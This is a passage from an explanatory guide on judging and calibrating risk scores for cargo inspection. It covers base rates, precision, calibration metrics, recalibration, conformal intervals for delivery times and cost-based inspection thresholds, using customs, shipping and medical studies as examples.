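At a base rate of 7%, 70 of every 1,000 declarations are illegal. The published rates then imply about 269 flags, of which 56 are correct and 213 are false. Of the 731 declarations that pass, 14 (about 1.9%) are illegal. An inspector would open about five flagged declarations to find an illegal one, compared with about fourteen chosen at random. That would save a lot of work, but about four out of five importers who waited for an inspection would have done nothing wrong.

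In *Higher Precision, Faster Deployment* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Bin Ramli tries to improve on these results. He uses the same method but adds new inputs, such as the ratio of tax to declared value, and removes a column whose values customs would know only after an inspection. His model raised 2,235 true flags and 7,871 false ones, so its precision was 22%. Its detection rate was 79%. An inspector would need about 4.5 inspections per find instead of 4.8.

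The 5.8% that the preprint describes as a cut in false positives is the relative rise in precision. Of 1,000 LITE DATE flags, 208 would be true and 792 false. On the same declarations, the new model would raise about 935 flags, 206 true and 729 false. That is about 8% fewer false flags and roughly two fewer true ones. The preprint also presents a rise in accuracy from 75.4% to 79% as an improvement, but at a base rate of about 7%, a program that flagged nothing would be around 93% accurate.

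The two models were also probably not tested on the same data. The preprint's error rates and counts imply a test set of roughly 38,600 declarations. Bin Ramli's script sets aside a fifth of the data for testing, so his file would have had about 190,000 rows, while the WCO describes a dataset of 100,000. His script also chooses the threshold that works best on the test cases and then reports results on those same cases, which inflates the results. The effect is probably small with so many cases, but the improvement he claims is also small.

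A bigger limitation is that both the declarations and their inspection results are synthetic, so the test can't establish how many real fraudsters either model would catch. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) describes a payment fraud screening rule that fired less often on synthetic fraud than on real fraud, so a threshold tuned on the synthetic data would have been far too permissive in use. The WCO's data may not have that flaw, but only real inspections can settle the question. Bin Ramli's test does not support his claim that the model is ready for operational deployment.

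LITE DATE has a higher precision than the hypothetical carrier's model (20.8% against 13.9%), but its flags are much weaker evidence. According to Bin Ramli's comparison, LITE DATE flags about 25% of legal declarations. Its flag therefore multiplies the odds of fraud by only about 3.2, while a flag from the carrier's model multiplies the odds of dangerous goods by 16. LITE DATE's precision is higher because its test data had a base rate about seven times as high. At a base rate of 1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 3%. Precision figures from two suppliers are comparable only if their base rates are similar.

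Precision also depends on how many cases the user inspects. In *DATE*, Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) tested the original model on five years of customs import data. In the test portion, 2.24% of declarations were illegal, and inspecting the top-scoring 1% gave a precision of 92.7%. Out of 10,000 declarations, the user would inspect 100 and find about 93 illegal ones. But the 10,000 would include 224 illegal declarations, so about 131 would pass, and the detection rate by count is only around 41% despite the high precision. The finds accounted for 49.3% of the revenue at stake, so they included some of the most valuable cases.

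### Where a base rate comes from

A real carrier has to estimate its own base rate, usually from inspections, and published inspection figures are easy to misuse.

The best-known figure for containers comes from the World Shipping Council, which reported that 11.39% of the cargo shipments governments inspected in 2024 had deficiencies, and 10.36% in 2025. These figures measure deficiencies among inspected shipments, so they shouldn't be used as the base rate for undeclared dangerous goods. If the carrier put 11.39% into Bayes' rule, it would calculate a precision of 67% for its model and expect two out of three flags to be right. If the true base rate is 1%, only one in seven will be.

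One reason not to do this is that most of the deficiencies are faults in placards or stowage, not hidden cargo. Of the 77,688 containers inspected in 2024, only 913, or about 1.2%, had documentation problems, according to ICHCA International's *WSC report reveals 11.39% deficiency rate found by government cargo inspection programmes*. It does not count undeclared dangerous goods separately. Some of the documentation problems may be undeclared goods and others clerical errors, so even 1.2% is only a rough indication of how often dangerous goods go undeclared.

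Authorities also often open containers because something about them looks suspicious. Deficiency rates in 2024 ranged from less than 2% in Chile to 55% in the Netherlands. Yarwood and Storrs-Fox say this range may reflect how each country selects containers and what its inspectors look for, as well as how well shippers comply. The carrier's model would have a precision of about 25% at a base rate of 2%, and about 95% at a base rate of 55%. The average of such different programmes does not describe any of them well.

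Comparing years is also risky when the reporting countries change. PortNews' *World Shipping Council says 10.36% of inspected cargo units had safety defects* gives rates for every year since 2017, with a low of 6.54% in 2019 and a high of 11.39% in 2024. The seven countries that reported for 2025 include Sweden but not Canada, which reported for 2024. The overall rate fell by 1.03 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, and a small shift in where inspections take place can change it by more than that. If 1,600 of the 2024 inspections, about 2% of the total, had taken place in a country with a 2% rate instead of one with a 55% rate, the overall rate would have been 1.1 points lower.

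In Lloyd's List's *'Stunning amount' of container deficiencies reported in 2024*, World Shipping Council chief executive Joe Kramek applies the 11% figure to all world trade and says that some 25 million deficient containers would move through ports and on ships each year. Lloyd's List cautions that the sample is very small compared with global trade. The Maritime Executive's *Number of Containers Lost Overboard Rises for a Second Year, Reports WSC* puts the 2025 total at about 280 million containers, roughly 3,000 for each one inspected.

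The sample's main weakness is how governments picked the containers, and more inspections of the same kind would not fix it. If they had picked the 93,079 containers at random from world trade, the margin of error would be only about 0.2 percentage points. Schuler (2026), in *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies*, rightly warns against reading 10.36% as a failure rate for all containers.

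Heavy inspection can give a better estimate of the base rate, because officials have less choice over what to inspect. *Inspecting less to inspect better* (Geourjon, Laporte and colleagues, 2012) reports that customs officers in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal physically inspected large numbers of containers and generally found fraud in fewer than 3% of cases. This is probably closer to the base rate than a figure from targeted checks, but it covers only the fraud that officers found and recorded. Geourjon and colleagues name the lack of reliable data on detected fraud as the main obstacle to building risk models. Random checks give the least biased estimate of a base rate. Geourjon and colleagues recommend choosing a significant proportion of inspections at random, though mainly so that traders and corrupt officials cannot learn the selection rules and work around them.

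A carrier that trusts its model's error rates can try to work backwards from the share of bookings that it flags:

$$b = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{d - f} = \frac{0.0575 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.01$$

This recovers the 1%, but a small error in the false positive rate can change the result a lot. If the true rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, the same 5,750 flags would imply a base rate of about 0.3%. It is safer to calculate precision for a range of plausible base rates. If the carrier believes that between 0.5% and 2% of its bookings are bad, it should expect between 7% and 25% of its flags to be right. Once inspectors have opened a few hundred flagged containers, they can measure precision directly.

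### Base-rate neglect

People who know the base rate often give it too little weight. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told one group that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five sketches and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. By Bayes' rule, if the right answer for a sketch is 50% in the first group, it is about 84% in the second. The average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

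The participants used the base rate correctly when they had no sketch. But a sketch with no useful information about the man's profession moved the typical answer to 50% in both groups. A clerk who reads a vague but slightly odd cargo description might make the same mistake and forget that almost all such bookings are harmless.

Training in a field does not reliably prevent the error. For *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (1978), Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students how likely it is that someone who tests positive has a disease, if the disease affects 1 in 1,000 people and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. If the test catches every case, testing 1,000 people produces one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and 27 said 95%. Manrai and colleagues repeated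 the question with 61 people at a Boston-area hospital for *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014). Fourteen answered correctly, and 95% was again the most common answer.

The same information is easier to use as whole numbers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students fifteen problems of this type in different formats. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with percentages and in 46% with natural frequencies, which are counts that all start from one population. The same researchers later tested 48 physicians on four diagnostic problems, and the rate of correct reasoning rose from 10% with percentages to 46% with natural frequencies.

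Later studies found a smaller benefit. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined results from 35 articles. The share of correct answers rose from about 4% with probabilities to about 24% with natural frequencies, which still left about three-quarters of answers wrong. Researchers also disagree about why the format helps. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that it suits the way people learn from experience, by counting cases. Barbey and Sloman argue in *Base-Rate Respect* (2007) that it helps by showing which groups are part of which others, and that other ways of showing this should help too.

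Both explanations support using counts that reflect the base rate. "The model flags 80 of every 100 bad bookings and 5 of every 100 good ones" uses whole numbers but leaves out how rare bad bookings are, so the reader still has to do the whole calculation. "Of every 5,750 bookings flagged, about 800 hold undeclared dangerous goods" gives the reader the result. These experiments tested students and medical staff on written problems, not freight inspectors at work. Unlike those participants, an inspector who has opened fifty flagged containers and found seven bad ones will have a fair idea of how often flags are right without using a formula. Inspectors get no such experience with passes, because nobody opens those containers.

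## Check the score against recorded outcomes

A company can test whether a score is calibrated by comparing old scores with what later happened. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes what perfect calibration would give a user. The losses from acting on the score would match, on average, the losses the score implied, and the user couldn't reduce those losses by adjusting the scores first, for example by treating every 5% as 8%. No real score is perfectly calibrated, so the company's task is to find out where the score is wrong and by how much.

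### Building a reliability table

The company should test the original scores that clerks saw when they made their decisions. Running the current model on old bookings isn't a fair test, because the supplier may have trained it on them. The company then matches each score to an outcome, using the event and period that the supplier stated. It should also record any action that the score prompted. If a dispatcher reroutes a load after a warning of lateness and the load arrives on time, the warning may still have been right.

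Next, the company groups cases with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share of its cases that turned out bad. The reliability table below shows this comparison for the hypothetical carrier. It assumes that inspectors eventually opened all 100,000 containers, whereas a real carrier would have no outcomes for most of the bookings it passed.

| Score | Bookings | Bad bookings implied by the score | Bad bookings found | Observed rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
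|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84,250 | 84 | 90 | 0.11% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 110 | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 160 | 8.0% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 2,750 | 275 | 280 | 10.2% | 0.6 |
| 45% | 1,000 | 450 | 360 | 36.0% | 1.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,009 | 1,000 | 1.0% | |

The carrier flags every booking with a score of 5% or more, so the last three groups make up its 5,750 flags, of which 800 are correct.

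In the 5% group, 160 of 2,000 bookings were bad, an observed rate of 8%. The standard error measures how far such a rate typically strays by chance:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{2000}} \approx 0.006$$

The standard error is 0.6 percentage points, so two standard errors on either side of the recorded 8% give a range of about 6.8% to 9.2%. The predicted 5% is outside that range, so chance is very unlikely to explain the extra 60 bad bookings, and the model understates the risk in this group. It overstates the risk in its highest group, where it predicted 45% and the recorded rate was 36%. The two errors nearly cancel, so a carrier that checked only the total would conclude that the model was almost exactly right.

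The standard error assumes that the bookings are independent. If most of the 160 bad bookings came through one forwarder, the real uncertainty is much larger, so the carrier should count the separate shippers and forwarders involved before relying on the standard error.

### How few events a small sample holds

For rare events, the precision of an observed rate depends mainly on the number of bad cases. With *k* bad cases, the standard error is roughly 1/√*k* of the rate, or about 8% of the rate for 160 bad cases, 25% for 16 and 50% for 4.

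Suppose the carrier had only 200 bookings with a score of 5%, and 16 were bad. The observed rate would still be 8%, but the standard error would be 1.9 points and the range would run from about 4% to 12%. That range includes 5%, so the carrier could not reject the score as it could with 2,000 bookings. A sample of 500 bookings from the whole carrier would contain only about five bad ones, too few to check even one row of the table.

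Low scores are the hardest to check. In 1,000 bookings with a true risk of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance of finding no bad bookings. If the true risk were twice as high, the chance would still be 14%. A clean sample of that size is therefore weak evidence that 0.1% is right. At a true risk of 0.1%, finding 16 bad bookings would take about 16,000 inspections. A buyer who receives a reliability chart from a supplier should ask how many bad cases each point represents.

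### The Brier score

The Brier score sums up a whole set of predictions in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a bad case and 0 for a good one:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A booking with a score of 5% adds 0.9025 to the sum if it is bad and 0.0025 if it is good. The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. If every booking in a group has exactly the score shown in the reliability table, the carrier's model has a Brier score of 0.0084.

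*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) sets out a standard way to split such a score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the calibration part. It is the average squared gap between the score and the observed rate in each group, so a lower value is better. Resolution reflects discrimination. It is the average squared gap between each group's observed rate and the overall base rate, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, which no model can change. For the carrier, the split is

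$$0.0001 - 0.0016 + 0.0099 = 0.0084$$

The split only works if several cases share a score. According to the review, algorithms often give every case a slightly different score, and then the reliability term equals the whole Brier score. So the carrier has to group its bookings first, as in the table.

When an event is rare, a forecast can get a good Brier score without being useful. A forecaster who gave every booking a 1% risk would score 0.0099, which seems excellent on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, but the forecast would not help anyone choose which container to open. The carrier's model, which catches 80% of the bad bookings, scores only 0.0015 lower. Correcting all of its calibration errors would lower its score by another 0.0001. Reporting that the model's Brier score is 15% lower than the constant forecast's is more informative.

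Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against comparing Brier scores across datasets with different base rates. At a port where 10% of bookings are bad, the constant forecast would score 0.09, nine times its score at the carrier, even though the forecast is no worse. A low score also does not prove that a model is calibrated. In one of Hoessly's simulations, with 300 cases per run, perfect predictions had a median score of 0.054, and predictions that were ten percentage points too high had a median of 0.064. The middle 95% of scores for the perfect predictions ran from 0.037 to 0.074, so a single score of 0.06 could easily have come from either set of predictions.

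Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, raises the more basic objection that the score can favour a forecaster who declares a real danger impossible. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster always gives it zero probability, and another always gives it 1 in 400. The Brier score favours the first, because a constant forecast of zero beats any constant forecast more than twice the true probability. Jewson prefers a likelihood score, which depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then occurs gets the worst possible likelihood score.

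Jewson acknowledges that the argument rests on intuition, and which forecast is better depends on how it will be used. If the true risk is 0.1% and the carrier inspects only bookings above 0.2%, a forecast of zero leads to the right decision, while a forecast of 1 in 400 (0.25%) leads to a needless inspection. If the carrier inspects everything above 0.05%, a forecast of zero leads it to skip an inspection it should have made. One wrongly recorded outcome can also dominate the likelihood score, so a port clerk's typing error could decide which supplier wins a contract.

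### Expected calibration error

Many suppliers and researchers report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead, a measure that *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) traces to Naeini and colleagues. It is the average gap between score and observed rate, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{N}\,\left|\,\text{observed rate}_g - \text{average score}_g\,\right|$$

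The ECE for the carrier's table is only about 0.17 percentage points, even though the model's scores are three points too low in one group and nine points too high in another. The ECE is small because 94% of the bookings are in the two lowest groups, where the gaps are tiny. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes the same crowding at the high end of the scale, where modern classifiers often put most of their confidence values. The few groups that hold most of the cases determine nearly all of the ECE, wherever they are on the scale.

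The result also depends on how the analyst draws the groups. If the carrier used only two groups, split at a score of 50%, all its bookings would fall into the lower group and the errors at 5% and 45% would cancel, reducing the ECE to 0.009 points. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that grouping can hide opposite errors in this way, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes grouped estimates as inherently biased and highly sensitive to the number of groups.

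*Understanding Model Calibration* reports that groups of equal size, a common remedy, reduce the bias, but they wouldn't help this carrier much. With five groups of 20,000, all the flagged bookings would be in the top group with 14,250 passed ones. The scores in that group imply about 929 bad bookings and inspectors found about 915, so the two large errors would again be hidden.

Using many narrow groups creates the opposite problem. In a group of 100 bookings with a score of 5%, the observed rate will typically differ from 5% by a point or two through chance, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Every such gap adds to the ECE. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) found that, with little data, a perfectly calibrated model can have a higher measured error than a mediocre one. Gopalan and colleagues note that no finite sample is enough to estimate the ungrouped ECE in general, because a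 model can produce unlimited different scores and have a different error at each.

A forecaster who gave every booking 1% would have an ECE of zero and appear better than the carrier's model. The ECE is therefore a poor basis for choosing between suppliers unless a measure of discrimination accompanies it. The full reliability table, with counts, takes little more space and shows where the errors are.

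### Errors near the threshold matter most

A calibration error changes a decision only if it moves a case across the threshold. Russell (2020), in *Targeted Recalibration Using Single-knot Splines to Improve the Clinical Utility*, gives a medical example. An American guideline recommended statins for people with at least a 7.5% risk of a serious heart or artery problem within ten years. If a model estimates a group of patients' risk at 10% when it is actually 6%, they will all get a drug that they shouldn't take under the guideline.

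The carrier currently flags every booking with a score of 5% or more, so neither of its two large errors affects which containers it opens. Suppose it runs short of inspectors and raises the threshold to 7%. The 2,000 bookings with a score of 5% will then pass despite their observed rate of 8%, and this three-point error will let 160 bad bookings through. The nine-point error in the top group still doesn't affect which containers it opens, because both 45% and 36% are above the threshold.

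Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, show that a model can support the best decision at a given threshold even if it is miscalibrated elsewhere, as long as each case's score and true risk fall on the same side of that threshold. If the base rate is uncertain, they want good calibration across all the scores that could become relevant. A carrier that also uses the score to set a surcharge needs accurate percentages wherever it charges one.

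The carrier should choose the score groups in its table to fit its inspection threshold. If the threshold is 5%, a single group running from 1% to 10% mixes bookings that it inspects with bookings that it doesn't. It would learn more from separate groups just below and just above 5%, each with enough bad cases to give a useful error bar.

### Repairing the percentages

If the ranking is good but the percentages are wrong, the carrier can keep the model and convert its scores. This is recalibration. According to Russell, the most common method is logistic recalibration, which dates from 1958. Machine-learning researchers usually call it Platt scaling. It works on log odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event:

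$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

Software fits *a* and *b* to the recorded outcomes. Changing *a* moves all the scores up or down, and a value of *b* below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle. The same method can turn risk points into probabilities by using the points in place of the old log odds.

The method adjusts only two numbers, so it needs relatively little data, but it can't correct an error in one part of the scale without affecting the rest. Fitting it to the carrier's table gives *a* ≈ −0.21 and *b* ≈ 0.92. The 45% scores fall to about 40%, roughly halfway to the observed 36%. The 5% scores rise only to 5.1%, so the error that would matter at a 7% threshold remains.

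Isotonic recalibration is more flexible. It replaces each score with an observed rate, but never gives a higher old score a lower new one. In the carrier's table, the observed rates already rise with the score, so 5% becomes 8% and 45% becomes 36%. If the 10% group had an observed rate of only 7%, the method would merge it with the 5% group and give both their combined rate of about 7.4%. Merging neighbours until no reversals are left is called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method does nearly as well as the best possible order-preserving adjustment for a wide range of ways to count losses.

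The flexibility of isotonic recalibration makes it prone to overfitting when there is little data. If the three highest-scoring bookings in the sample all happened to be bad, it would assign 100% to every later booking that scored as high. Russell warns that flexible methods carry this risk. A carrier with a few dozen bad bookings is usually safer with the logistic method. Whichever method it uses, it should test the repaired scores on later bookings that it did not use for the repair.

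Recalibration has improved delivery forecasts in practice. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck, 2026) studied more than five million online orders from an unnamed industrial partner. A machine-learning classifier assigned a probability to each possible delivery day. The day it rated most probable was correct for 58.5% of test orders before recalibration and 64.4% after isotonic recalibration. The company's existing rule-based system, which uses fixed transit tables, was correct for 49.5%.

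Ye and colleagues also point out that recalibration can't separate risky orders from safe ones with the same original forecast, because it gives them all the same new probability. A model that gives smugglers and honest shippers the same scores needs better data to tell them apart.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Suppliers often train models on a sample with far more bad cases than normal trade, because a model learns little from a handful of examples. If the carrier knows both base rates, it can correct the inflated scores before it has collected any outcomes of its own:

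$$\text{corrected odds} = \text{score odds} \times \frac{\text{odds at the new base rate}}{\text{odds at the training base rate}}$$

Suppose the supplier trained its model on data in which half the bookings were bad, and the model gives a new booking a score of 0.9. The score odds are 9 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1, and the carrier's base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The corrected odds are

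$$9 \times \frac{1/99}{1} = \frac{1}{11}$$

which is a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8%. In the same way, a score of 0.5 becomes 1%, and even 0.99 becomes only 50%. The correction is the same as logistic recalibration with *b* fixed at 1 and *a* calculated from the two base rates. It leaves the ranking unchanged.

The correction assumes that only the base rate differs between the carrier's bookings and the training data. Bad bookings at the carrier must look like bad bookings in the training data, and good bookings must look like good ones. Flores and colleagues explain that this is plausible when the hidden condition causes the evidence, as a disease causes symptoms. Undeclared batteries could similarly lead to a vague description or an odd declared weight, whether such bookings are common or rare. The original score must also be calibrated for the training data, because the correction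 carries over any error in that score.

The assumption can fail if the supplier's 500 bad bookings are all ones that inspectors caught. The shippers behind them were probably the careless ones, and other dishonest shippers using the carrier may write much more convincing paperwork. The assumption can also fail if shippers learn which words raise an alert and stop using them. In both cases, bad bookings will score lower than those in the training data, and the corrected percentages will be wrong.

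When the evidence causes the event, the correction can make the scores less accurate. Suppose deliveries are late 20% of the time in storms and 5% of the time in calm weather, and a model that uses the weather forecast gives exactly those scores. Storms affect 10% of deliveries in summer and 40% in winter, so the base rate rises from 6.5% to 11%. The scores are still right in winter, because the model gives more deliveries the 20% score. If the company applied the correction, it would raise 20% to about 31% and 5% to about 9%, and would predict that 17% of winter deliveries would be late instead of the true 11%.

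The carrier can check the correction once it has recorded some outcomes. If the corrected scores on a set of bookings add up to 50 but inspectors find 120 bad bookings in that set, something other than the base rate has probably changed, or the carrier's estimate of the base rate was wrong.

### Conformal prediction for arrival times

Some logistics forecasts give a time instead of a probability, and a planner needs to know how far off it could be. Split conformal prediction turns such a forecast into an interval with a mathematical guarantee. To get intervals that contain the actual arrival time 90% of the time, a company would follow these steps:

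1. Train a forecasting model on one set of past shipments.
2. Use it to forecast the arrival times of 999 other past shipments.
3. Record how many hours each forecast was off, ignoring the direction, and sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 900th smallest error as the margin.
5. Add the margin to each new forecast and subtract it to get the interval.

*Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for choosing the margin. With *n* past errors, the margin is the *k*th smallest, where *k* is *n* + 1 times the desired coverage, rounded up. For 999 past errors and 90% coverage, *k* is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. If the 900th smallest error is six hours and the model forecasts arrival at 14:00, the interval runs from 08:00 to 20:00.

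If the new shipment is exchangeable with the 999 past ones, meaning that shuffling all 1,000 wouldn't change the probabilities, then its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted order. In 900 of those places, the error is no larger than the margin, so the interval has at least a 90% probability of containing the true arrival time. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, though a poor model produces wide intervals.

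The "+ 1" counts the new shipment and matters most for small samples. With nine past errors, the margin equals the largest error, and with only eight, no finite margin can guarantee 90%.

The 90% is an average over possible sets of past shipments as well as over new ones. A margin calculated from 999 past errors will usually cover between 88% and 92% of new shipments in the long run.

The coverage guarantee is an average over all types of shipment. Suppose 80% of a company's shipments are on short lanes, where the intervals are right 95% of the time, and 20% are on long lanes, where they are right 70% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but customers on long lanes get much less reliable intervals. A planner therefore can't assume that the guarantee holds for a particular lane or shipment.

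Abid and colleagues found this pattern in ambulance trips in southern Sweden in 2020 and 2021. They used a neural network to forecast travel times and calculated a single margin of 8.8 minutes. The intervals were meant to cover 90% of trips, and they covered 89.1% of test trips overall but only about 83% of the longest quarter. Separate margins for emergency, urgent and routine trips didn't solve this, because each margin still applied to short and long trips alike.

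A different method worked better. It estimated a lower and an upper limit for each trip, then adjusted them using past errors. Coverage was between 88.9% and 91.6% in every distance group, but the average interval grew from 17.6 to 20.8 minutes.

Results in live use may be somewhat worse than these. Before testing, the researchers removed trips with implausible average speeds, which they calculated from the recorded travel times. A dispatcher can't know in advance which trips will end up with such a record. The researchers also repeated the test on twenty random splits of the data, and average coverage was almost exactly 90%. Random splitting mixes old and new trips, which makes the cases close to exchangeable, so the repeated tests are weak evidence of how the margin would perform the following year.

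### Measured coverage on delivery orders

Ye and colleagues ran a harder test on their online orders, which date from July 2023 to November 2024. According to *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting* (2025), the earlier conference version of their study, they kept the last two months for testing. The models therefore had to forecast a later period than the one covered by their training data.

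Their conformal method differs slightly from the steps above. It keeps the sign of each past error when adding it to the forecast, so an interval can extend further on the late side than on the early side. One version pools all past errors, and another uses only errors from orders with similar forecasts. The table compares the target with the share of test orders that arrived within each interval.

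| Forecast | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target | Average width at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, no recalibration | 42.7% | 60.0% | 76.8% | 2.7 days |
| Classifier, isotonic recalibration | 61.9% | 77.6% | 90.1% | 2.9 days |
| Conformal, all errors pooled | 81.7% | 90.7% | 95.3% | 3.4 days |
| Conformal, errors grouped by forecast | 82.9% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.0 days |

The original classifier's 90% intervals were wrong for 40% of orders instead of 10%. Isotonic recalibration removed more than half of the excess errors, and both conformal versions met the 90% target. Grouping the errors also narrowed the intervals, because orders with predictable delivery times no longer needed the same margin as unpredictable ones.

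These are strong results for a test on later data, but they cover a single ground carrier service and only orders that arrived within ten days of the promised date. They therefore exclude parcels that went missing for weeks. The figures are also averages over all test orders, so some routes could still have much lower coverage.

Good coverage doesn't guarantee good decisions. Ye and colleagues note that giving every order the same range of delivery times can satisfy the coverage guarantee exactly while being useless for choosing a warehouse. They compared forecasts in a simulator built on data from the Chinese retailer JD.com, where software used each forecast to choose warehouses and carriers. The grouped conformal forecast cut total cost by 6.7% compared with the original forecast. A recalibrated classifier cut it by 7.1%, although the same type of classifier had covered only 83.5% of the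 company's orders at the 90% target. The difference in cost is small, and live savings could differ. Still, a company that wants cheaper deliveries should test directly whether a forecast reduces their cost.

Any of these intervals can fail when conditions change. If a port strike doubles the usual delays, a margin based on errors from before the strike will be too short. *CONTINA* (2025), a study of traffic demand, describes online versions of the method that widen the intervals after too many recent misses and narrow them after too few. These versions need outcomes to arrive quickly, and the first shipments in a strike will still be later than promised.

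Ye and colleagues describe a related method, Venn–Abers prediction, for yes-or-no events such as undeclared dangerous goods. It adds the new booking to the past cases twice, once as good and once as bad, and repeats the isotonic recalibration each time, which gives two probabilities that the booking is bad. If the booking joins a group of 200 past bookings of which 16 were bad, the two are 16 in 201 and 17 in 201, or 8.0% and 8.5%. If it joins a group of four bookings, none bad, they are 0% and 20%. For exchangeable cases, the probability calculated with the true outcome is perfectly calibrated, but nobody knows which of the two that is until someone opens the container. A wide gap means the score rests on very few comparable bookings.

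## Set the threshold from costs and capacity

A calibrated score gives the probability that a container is bad. Whether the container is worth opening also depends on what an inspection costs and what it prevents.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an inspection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* if the container is bad. If the probability of a bad container is *p*, releasing it costs *pL* on average, while inspecting it always costs *C*. Inspection is cheaper when

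$$pL > C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Each inspection costs the hypothetical carrier $500, including the delay to the customer, and its inspectors find everything. Each bad container it misses costs $20,000 on average. Most undeclared goods arrive without trouble, so the $20,000 average could come from a 1 in 5,000 chance of a ship fire that costs $100 million. The threshold is 500/20,000, or 2.5%.

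No booking in the carrier's reliability table has a score between 1% and 5%, so a threshold of 2.5% flags the same 5,750 bookings as before.

| Policy | Inspections | Bad containers missed | Cost of inspections | Loss from misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect none | 0 | 1,000 | $0 | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Inspect the flagged | 5,750 | 200 | $2.9 million | $4.0 million | $6.9 million |
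| Inspect all | 100,000 | 0 | $50.0 million | $0 | $50.0 million |

Moving the threshold in either direction would cost more. Also opening the 10,000 bookings that score 1% would cost $5 million but prevent only $2.2 million in losses. Releasing the 2,000 that score 5% would save $1 million but add $3.2 million in losses.

The carrier needs only a rough estimate of the loss per miss. Any figure between $10,000 and $50,000 puts the threshold between 5% and 1%, so the carrier would inspect the same bookings. If managers can't put a price on a miss, they can ask how many clean containers they would open to find one bad one. An answer of 39 gives a threshold of 1 in 40, which is 2.5% again.

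Textbooks often write the rule in terms of the two kinds of error. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give it as

$$t = \frac{\text{cost of a false positive}}{\text{cost of a false positive} + \text{benefit of a true positive}}$$

The benefit of a true positive is the cost of a miss minus the cost of a correct flag. For the carrier, that is $20,000 minus the $500 it still pays to inspect the bad container, or $19,500. The threshold is then 500/(500 + 19,500), the same 2.5%. Using the full $20,000 as the benefit would leave out the cost of inspecting bad containers. The error is trivial here (2.4% instead of 2.5%), but if an inspection cost $10,000, the threshold would come out as 33% instead of 50%.

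If inspectors find the dangerous goods in only 80% of the bad containers they open, inspecting a bad container prevents $16,000 in losses on average instead of $20,000. The threshold rises to 500/16,000, or 3.1%. The carrier would still inspect the same 5,750 bookings, but its total cost would rise to $10.1 million because inspectors would miss the goods in 160 of the 800 bad containers they opened.

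### Why 50% is rarely right

A program that picks the more likely label has a threshold of 50%. Under the cost-loss rule, that threshold is right only if a miss costs exactly twice as much as an inspection, so a miss would have to cost the carrier $1,000. The carrier's highest score is 45%, so a 50% threshold would flag nothing and cost $20 million.

Wynants and colleagues calculate a threshold for ADNEX, a medical model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness, and put it at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected cancer and 5% for an unneeded operation. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80 percentage points, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Minimising the number of wrong classifications would give a threshold of 31%, because it treats a missed cancer and an unneeded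 operation as equally bad.

In the study data, 41% of patients had cancer. The model detected 98% of cancers at a threshold of 6% and 76% at a threshold of 50%. Per 1,000 patients, raising the threshold from 6% to 50% would spare about 170 women an unneeded operation but miss about 90 more cancers.

The right threshold can also be well above 50%. Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%, for a conviction. Similarly, accusing a shipper of fraud calls for a much higher threshold than opening a container.

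### When inspectors are short

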